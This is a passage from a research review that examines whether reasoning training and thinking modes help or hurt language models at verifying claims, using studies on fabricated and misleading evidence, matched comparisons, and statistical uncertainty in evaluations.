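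Every claim in the test was false, which limits what the result shows. A model that gives more weight to detailed, consistent evidence would appear gullible on this test but might do better on true claims with honest evidence. Human experts also judged 89.5% of the fabrications credible, and the models could not look anything up.

Wan and colleagues tried to fix this by having another model write a warning about the deceptive purpose behind each piece of evidence. With GPT-4.1's warnings, Qwen-turbo's average rating fell from 4.05 to 2.71. They did not test the warnings on evidence that was not deceptive, so the warnings may make a model discount any evidence that follows them.

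### Impossible statistics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice when false evidence contains proof that something is wrong with it. Each trial showed the model a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and asked for the model's own estimate. The experiment varied how one source, usually an analyst, presented a figure. The analyst might give only the number, describe a sound method, add valid statistics or add impossible ones.

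One message reported that 75% of 2,400 accounts had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of roughly

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{2400}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.017$$

or 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would take about 8 million accounts.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

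$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. If the other sources average 80%, the analyst reports 50% and the model estimates 65%, the index is (65 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.5.

When no other source agreed with the analyst, a description of a sound method moved the models' estimates a long way towards the analyst's figure. Technical jargon that didn't fit the problem had almost no effect. But the models largely failed to discount impossible statistics, which added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

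Thinking did little to help models distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley turned it on and off in three Claude models and Qwen3 32B, and report that index values for the two kinds of statistics were within 0.03 of each other in both modes. In three of the four models, thinking slightly or moderately increased the effect of a well-described method. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. The index gap between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 after supervised training to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

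When a prompt asked them to review the analyst's message on its own, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its chains of thought, more often than any other model whose reasoning was available. In about half of those cases, the model still endorsed the analyst. In one chain of thought, it called the interval unrealistic for customer data and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

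Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions to the prompt. The most detailed was a checklist of flaws to look for, such as intervals too narrow for the sample. They conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures look more favourable to the prompts than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the index for impossible statistics, then for valid ones.

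| Model | No added instructions | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, 0.68 | 0.28, 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.38, 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.81 |

The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in every model, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. Opus did nearly as well with a general instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The models can therefore use this kind of evidence in their reasoning, at least partly, when a prompt tells them to. Pradhan and Goley note that a checklist naming the flaws in advance is unrealistic. A fact-checking system could instead have the models review each source separately before comparing them. The models would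 need to be asked for specific errors, though, because they also criticised every valid claim when they reviewed it alone.

### Claims with one unsupported condition

Evidence can also be accurate but support only part of a claim. Suppose the café's leaflet says that a small decaf contains 3 milligrams of caffeine and that a large one uses four times as much coffee. The claim is "The decaf contains 3 milligrams of caffeine, whatever size you order". The leaflet confirms the most noticeable part, the 3 milligrams, and a checker that stops there will accept the claim. To check "whatever size you order", it has to combine the leaflet's two statements, which imply that a large decaf contains about 12 milligrams.

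Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, describe this difference formally. Let $E$ be the evidence, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the conditions that a claim asserts, and $c^*$ the most salient of them, meaning the one that the evidence addresses most directly. The two procedures accept a claim when

$$\text{full check: } E \models c_i \text{ for every } i \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } E \models c^*$$

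where $\models$ means "supports". Ordinary benchmarks can't tell the two apart. Their false claims usually come from changing one prominent detail, such as a number or a name, so the shortcut catches them as well.

Liu, Rao and colleagues therefore wrote false claims in which the prominent part is correct. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the source, three relationships between those facts and three conclusions. It then altered one relationship or conclusion and wrote a claim based on the altered version. One author removed ambiguous or accidentally true claims, leaving about 200 each for clinical trials and scientific tables and 180 for charts. One false claim gave a breast cancer trial's tumour requirements correctly but said that women of any ethnic background could join, when the trial was open only to Japanese women. Spotting this error requires reading the last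 line of the entry requirements, not combining facts.

The table gives results for clinical trials. The last column averages the first and third.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected | Average, true and new false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 91.1% | 76.8% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% | 81% |
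| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 85.1% | 73.4% | 72% |

Every model rejected a smaller share of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims but only 73.4% of the new ones. On charts, Gemini's rate fell from 87.3% to 60.6%.

The experiment did not test reasoning models with thinking turned off, so it can't show how much reasoning helped or hurt. The nearest comparison is between o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary one. o4-mini's drop was larger on clinical trials and charts and smaller on tables. But it accepted far more true claims, and its average on clinical trials was 9 points higher. o4-mini seems to be the better checker overall but no less prone to this mistake.

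The difficulty appears to be in combining facts. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but adding the relationships between those facts helped.

Gemini caught more of the new false claims, but also rejected more true ones, when told to reject a claim if any part lacked support or to split it into parts first. These prompts moved Gemini along a trade-off curve that also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet's higher rejection rate mostly reflects a stricter threshold. Liu, Rao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on claims of this kind, with supervised examples and with reinforcement learning. They report, without giving figures, that it learned to reject more claims but did not get better at combining facts.

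Prompts can sometimes improve sensitivity as well as move the threshold. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models that read both images and text could find faults in written reasoning about a picture. The models caught 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error, and with each prompt they raised false alarms on 20% of sound examples. With a third prompt, aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50%. By the formula in the previous section, $d'$ was about 0.3 with the first prompt, 1.6 with the second and 1.3 with the third, so sensitivity was highest with the second prompt even though the models caught more omissions with the third.

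### False claims that cite real studies

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that cite real research but misrepresent it, for instance by generalising too far from one result. Fact-checkers at Health Feedback had explained what was wrong with each claim. The models could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", and "incorrect" was always the right verdict.

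With the full study in the prompt, GPT-5 detected 32.54% of the false claims when given short instructions and 74.60% when given detailed ones. Most of the improvement came from a drop in "not enough information" verdicts, from 46.8% to 9.5%. The share of false claims that it called correct fell only from 20.6% to 15.9%. The detailed prompt may have improved GPT-5's reading, or it may have led it to use the label "incorrect" when a study fails to support a claim.

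Ghafoor and colleagues also examined the explanations that models gave for correct verdicts. They used GPT-5 to split each explanation into reasoning paths, which run from the study's findings to the mismatch with the claim and then to a type of fallacy. A path passed if it matched the fact-checker's, or if it was faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. The table shows verdicts and path quality for three models.

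| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims detected, no documents | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Detected, full study and short prompt | 32.5% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Detected, full study and detailed prompt | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |
| Paths that matched the fact-checker's | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Paths that passed overall | 81.7% | 80.3% | 86.9% |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5 and Qwen had nearly the same detection rate, but GPT-5 followed the fact-checkers' reasoning almost twice as often. Most of the reasoning paths that differed from the fact-checkers' were also acceptable, so a model can justify a verdict soundly without giving the expert's reason. Opus had the lowest detection rate but the highest share of acceptable paths. That share covers only the claims it got right, which may have been easier.

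The path scores are somewhat generous. GPT-5 was one of the three models that judged the paths, including those it had built. One author, who knew which model had written each path, rechecked paths that had failed the test of faithfulness to the study. For Qwen, the recheck raised the share of paths counted as faithful from 49.6% to 81.1%.

All three models detected the most false claims when they had no documents at all. A misrepresented study usually contains something that resembles the claim, which could mislead a model that looks only for some support. The models might also have memorised Health Feedback's published reviews, or they might reject most health claims that come without evidence. A set that contains only false claims can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether the models reject too many true claims, a weakness it shares with Qiu and colleagues' set of invented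 entries. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding claims that the evidence supports.

### Missing evidence, and what reasoning can repair

When the evidence leaves out something essential, reasoning training can make a model more likely to supply it itself. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often invented the missing context. They also tested Tülu 3, which was released in versions from each stage of training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made the model worse at declining unanswerable questions. This is unsurprising, since that stage typically rewards correct answers but not justified refusals.

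Reasoning therefore corrects some faults in evidence much better than others. It works well against short irrelevant passages, and against a misleading source when a sound one contradicts it. It does little by itself to catch impossible statistics, repeated sources or claims that fail on a minor condition, because the model has to choose to check for these and usually doesn't. It can hurt performance when fabricated evidence is detailed and consistent, or when the decisive fact is missing. The evidence that reasoning does harm is weaker than the evidence that models overlook faults, because the result on detailed fabrications comes from one model tested only on false claims, and the result on missing facts comes from answering questions, not judging claims.

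## What a fair comparison requires

Besides adding reasoning, developers usually change the training data, the rewards and often the prompt format, and any of these changes could explain why a reasoning model checks claims better or worse than its ordinary counterpart. In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, reasoning versions generally beat ordinary ones, but in the Ministral family they did worse on almost every dataset. The cause could be forgetting, different training data, too little training or a fault in the rewards, and the test scores aren't enough to determine which.

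Turning thinking on and off in one model avoids that problem. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used both methods to score how chatbots talk to people, on a quality it calls "warm restraint". In comparisons between separately trained models, reasoning seemed to do serious harm, lowering scores by 1.9 to 2.7 points. But among 11 models tested with thinking both on and off, three scored significantly better with it on and none scored significantly worse. So writing out the steps didn't cause the harm, though reasoning training still could have, since turning thinking on and off doesn't test the effect of training.

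### How the mode and the prompt change the result

Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave Qwen3 models mathematics and science questions with thinking off. A judge model found reasoning outside the block reserved for it in 92% to 100% of the answers. The prompt may be part of the reason, since the published example tells the model to reason step by step. A fact-checker can reason this way if it may explain its verdict, but not if it may return only a label.

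The same researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on 500 mathematics problems. The version trained only on long reasoning scored 86.7% and the one trained only on ordinary solutions scored 53.1%, a gap of 34 points. The version trained on both scored 86.1% with thinking on and 77.4% with it off, a gap of 9 points. With thinking off, it still wrote about seven times as much as the version trained only on ordinary solutions. Comparing one model with thinking on and off can therefore understate how much the written steps contribute. The 34-point gap is also an imperfect measure, because the long reasoning and the ordinary solutions came from different sources.

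Whether a model is tested with thinking on or off can reverse the conclusion about whether training helped. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after further reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 26.7% (from 3 to 8 of the 30 problems) with thinking off, but fell from 45.8% to 22.2% with thinking on.

Prompts can also distort the comparison. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compared models before and after training on written reasoning about conflicting evidence. With a minimal prompt, the untrained models' scores for factual grounding fell to between 0.03 and 0.11, while the trained models' scores stayed between 0.79 and 0.86. Much of that gap probably arose because only the trained models knew what the task was. When the comparison covered only answerable questions that the models had answered, the uncertainty ranges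 of the untrained and trained models overlapped in half of the 12 cases. Seo and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Including nine examples in the prompt removed most of the distilled Llama's lead on the LLM-AggreFact datasets.

### The matched joint test

People who say that reasoning training makes models less factual are claiming that one change has two effects. Yu and colleagues propose a test of exactly that claim. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability that an intervention produces, compared with a control, and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability. Higher is better for both. Then

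$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta R > \delta_R \text{ and } \Delta F < -\delta_F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trade-off exists for this intervention if reasoning improves by more than the margin $\delta_R$ and factual reliability falls by more than the margin $\delta_F$. Researchers must choose both margins before they see the results. If the intervention is a thinking switch, they must keep the weights and all other settings the same. If it is training, both versions must start from the same base and differ only in that training. The questions and marking method must also be the same.

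A fair comparison also accounts for uncertainty in the measured changes. Suppose both margins are 2 points, and an intervention raises a logic score by 6 points and lowers a fact-checking score by 3. Then $D = 1$. But if the plausible range for the loss is 1 to 5 points, the study hasn't established the effect, because the true loss could be smaller than the margin.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their own collection and 24 from a further search. None met it, even with the requirements on margins and uncertainty set aside. The studies described earlier show why. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of 12 reasoning models, the data, rewards and training method all changed together. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the weights fixed when they turned thinking on and off in Qwen3, but the prompts and the way the model picked its words also changed, and they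 didn't measure reasoning ability separately. Zhao, Hooi and Ng measured how much the models wrote rather than how well they reasoned.

This leaves the trade-off unproved but still possible, because a study that never measured both effects under matched conditions can neither confirm them nor rule them out. The 58 sources are also only a selection of the published work.

The R1-distilled Llama 70B may show the trade-off, since it scores 5 points lower on SimpleQA than its starting model. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because training on so much mathematics and code might have weakened the model's recall anyway. A proper control would be the same starting model trained on the same problems with only the answers.

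The test also checks only for harm. Someone choosing a fact-checker wants to know whether $\Delta F$ is positive, and the same matching rules would work for testing that.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Even a well-matched comparison can mislead if the test is small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If models $A$ and $B$ get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of $n$ items right, and each had its own random set of items, the standard error of the difference is

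$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

Seo and colleagues' cleaned test has 1,590 items, and the models of interest get about 83% of them right. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.83 \times 0.17 / 1590}$, or about 1.3 points. Distillation raised Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Llama's by 3.6. Two equally good models would differ by at least 1.7 points about 20% of the time, and by at least 3.6 points less than 1% of the time. So Qwen's gain could easily be due to chance, but Llama's probably isn't.

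That calculation is too pessimistic, because both models judged the same claims. If the sample happens to contain many hard claims, both scores fall and the difference between them barely moves. With $r$ as the correlation between the two models' results on each item, Miller's formula becomes

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.9. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined many thousands of pairs of models and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. This also gives 0.9 points here.

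When two checkers disagree on a test with two labels, exactly one of them is right, so only the disagreements affect the difference in their scores. Seo and colleagues report that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the cleaned items, which leaves about 234 disagreements. If the two Qwen models disagreed that often, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{234} \approx 15$ verdicts, and the distilled model's lead of roughly 27 verdicts would fall short of the usual threshold for significance. If they disagreed on only 160 items, the same lead would pass it. Publishing the verdicts item by item would show how often the two models disagreed, and so whether the lead is significant.

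These sums are approximate because they use macro F1 in place of accuracy. The cleaned test has 897 supported claims and 693 unsupported ones. A checker that gets 83% of each kind right has a macro F1 of 82.8. One that accepts 97% of the supported claims and rejects 65% of the unsupported ones gets the same number of claims right, but its macro F1 is 81.7. A difference in strictness alone can therefore change macro F1 by about a point.

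Several claims often come from one document, which makes the true uncertainty larger because a model that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. None of these formulas covers the added uncertainty from mislabelled claims or random variation between training runs.

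Other noise is easy to reduce. Wang found that random changes in a model's answers usually add more noise than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers to each question helps a good deal. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that averaging and pairing together reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

### What the test claims demand

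A large, well-matched test could still miss a benefit of reasoning if few of its claims call for any. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* examined this with GPT-4o-mini's explanations for nine of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, the same collection that ThinknCheck learned from. From the 24,100 explanations whose verdicts matched the human labels, the researchers read 1,000 and sorted them by their main strategy:

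- finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim
- interpreting something the document only implies
- noticing that the document lacks the information
- combining several pieces of information
- spotting that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
- checking a sequence of steps

Direct matching was by far the most common strategy, but its percentage is hard to determine because the paper's count of 27,988 is higher than the number of explanations kept. Either some explanations were counted more than once or the figure includes some that were discarded. The use of other strategies varied by dataset. Combining information was the main strategy for about half of the claims in one set of news summaries. Checking a sequence of steps never exceeded about 0.9% in any dataset.

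The method probably makes the claims look easier than they are. The researchers discarded every claim on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, and those are likely to include many of the hardest. The explanations also don't reliably show what a claim requires, since a verdict can be right even when a step in the explanation is false. In the paper's opening example, a small verifier trained on these explanations checks whether water boils at 100°C against a document that gives 212°F. Its output equates 100°C first with 100°F and then with 212°F, but it returns the correct verdict.

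Even so, a test dominated by direct matching must be very large to show the effect of reasoning. In the earlier example, a 20-point gain on one claim in ten raises the overall score by only 2 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, a test would need about 2,800 mixed claims to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If every claim took several steps, about 40 would give the same chance of detecting the 20-point gain. And if reasoning also lowered the score on the easy claims by 2 points, the overall gain would shrink to 0.2 points, and reasoning would appear to make no difference.

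An average can also hide differences between kinds of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, asked models to score clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Across eight judge setups, the models scored a flawed note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same judges would have looked dependable on a benchmark without omissions.

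### An experiment that would separate the effects

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of writing out the steps, researchers could train two versions of one starting model on the same problems in the same order, one with written reasoning and the other with answers only. Both versions and the starting model would then check claims with and without written reasoning. ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues' small verifier, comes fairly close to this design. The table shows macro F1 on the cleaned test.

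| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Direct answer | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | not reported | 67.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 80.9 | not reported |
| Trained on verdicts and rationales (ClearCheck) | 83.8 | 83.8 |

The scores down the first column show the effect of training on rationales, and those across the bottom row show the effect of writing them. The middle row is missing the score for the model trained only on verdicts when it is asked to reason. If that score were also 83.8, training on rationales would have been unnecessary for anyone willing to have the model write the extra text.

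ClearCheck trained on two responses to every example and its counterpart on only one, so ClearCheck saw far more text, which could explain some of its 2.9-point advantage. A full experiment should include one control with the same number of examples and another with the same number of training tokens, and researchers should train each version several times. They should also check the control for technical problems, which probably explain why ThinknCheck's verdict-only counterpart did badly.

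Token budgets also matter at the checking stage. If one version writes 600 tokens before each verdict, the other should be allowed a similar number, for instance by judging the claim several times and taking the most common verdict. With commercial models, researchers can often control only an effort setting. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tested whether models could identify a word's meaning in a sentence, warns that comparing each model at its best setting mixes ability with effort. With all three models set to "high", GPT-5.5 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 94.2%, the same order as at their best settings. But "high" may produce very different amounts of reasoning in different companies' models, so counting tokens is safer.

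Small formatting choices can also spoil the control. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned an R1-distilled Llama 8B on examples without reasoning. On a chemistry task, the share of responses with valid reasoning fell to 0% when the examples left out the reasoning block, but was 71% when they included an empty one. Researchers who tried only one format could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the data.

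The test set should include many claims that take several steps to check, some with insufficient evidence, and enough easy ones to show whether reasoning makes models worse at checking them. Researchers should report separately how many supported claims each version accepts and how many unsupported claims it rejects. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 11,000 claims with one verdict each, and LLM-AggreFact has well over that number. Adding tests of mathematics and factual recall would let the same experiment serve as Yu and colleagues' joint test.

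### The closest results so far

*VeriLogic* (2026) partly separates the effect of training from the effect of writing out reasoning in small open models. It used reinforcement learning to reward logical steps that a proof-checking program could verify, then tested the models on logic puzzles and on whether one sentence follows from another. When the models had to answer directly, they beat the best competing method by only 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. The gains were larger when they could write out their reasoning. ClearCheck, by contrast, did equally well either way. The difference may be because most of VeriLogic's tasks require long deductions.

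*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) comes closest to a matched test of large commercial models. Models read a passage from a legal document and the page it cited, then decided whether the page supported the passage. To make difficult errors, Verma kept the cited case and changed only the page number. In one example, the new page for a quotation about reading statements in context was about competition between Atlantic City casinos. Verma tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none" and then to "high". Verma asked for a rationale at both settings, but the examples in the prompt put the verdict first, so at "none" the rationale could hardly have influenced the verdict.

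Verma also tried a more detailed prompt, telling the model to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. The table shows the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught, then the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged.

| Prompt and effort | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, none | 48.5%, 15.6% | 64.0%, 14.6% |
| Basic, high | 59.8%, 13.1% | 82.0%, 14.4% |
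| Detailed, none | 66.3%, 22.6% | 91.0%, 24.2% |
| Detailed, high | 73.2%, 19.5% | 89.0%, 21.1% |

With the basic prompt, reasoning increased the number of errors caught without raising more false alarms, which a change in strictness can't explain. The sensitivity measure $d'$ rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 on opinions and from 1.4 to 2.0 on briefs. The briefs contain only about 100 citations of this kind, but an 18-point gain is too large to be due to chance.

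Clearer instructions, here in the form of a detailed prompt, again provided part of the gain that reasoning would otherwise have added. Verma concludes that the detailed prompt makes models more sceptical overall but not more selective, and false alarms did rise. Yet on briefs it raised $d'$ to about 2.0 without reasoning, and adding reasoning then made no difference. On opinions, adding reasoning to the detailed prompt still raised $d'$ from about 1.2 to 1.5.

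Some of the errors GPT-5.4 was counted as missing may not have been errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. The test also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because it compares settings within one model. Outside researchers can't measure that effect in a commercial model without access to the version from before the training, but they could in an open model with published training stages, such as OLMo 3.
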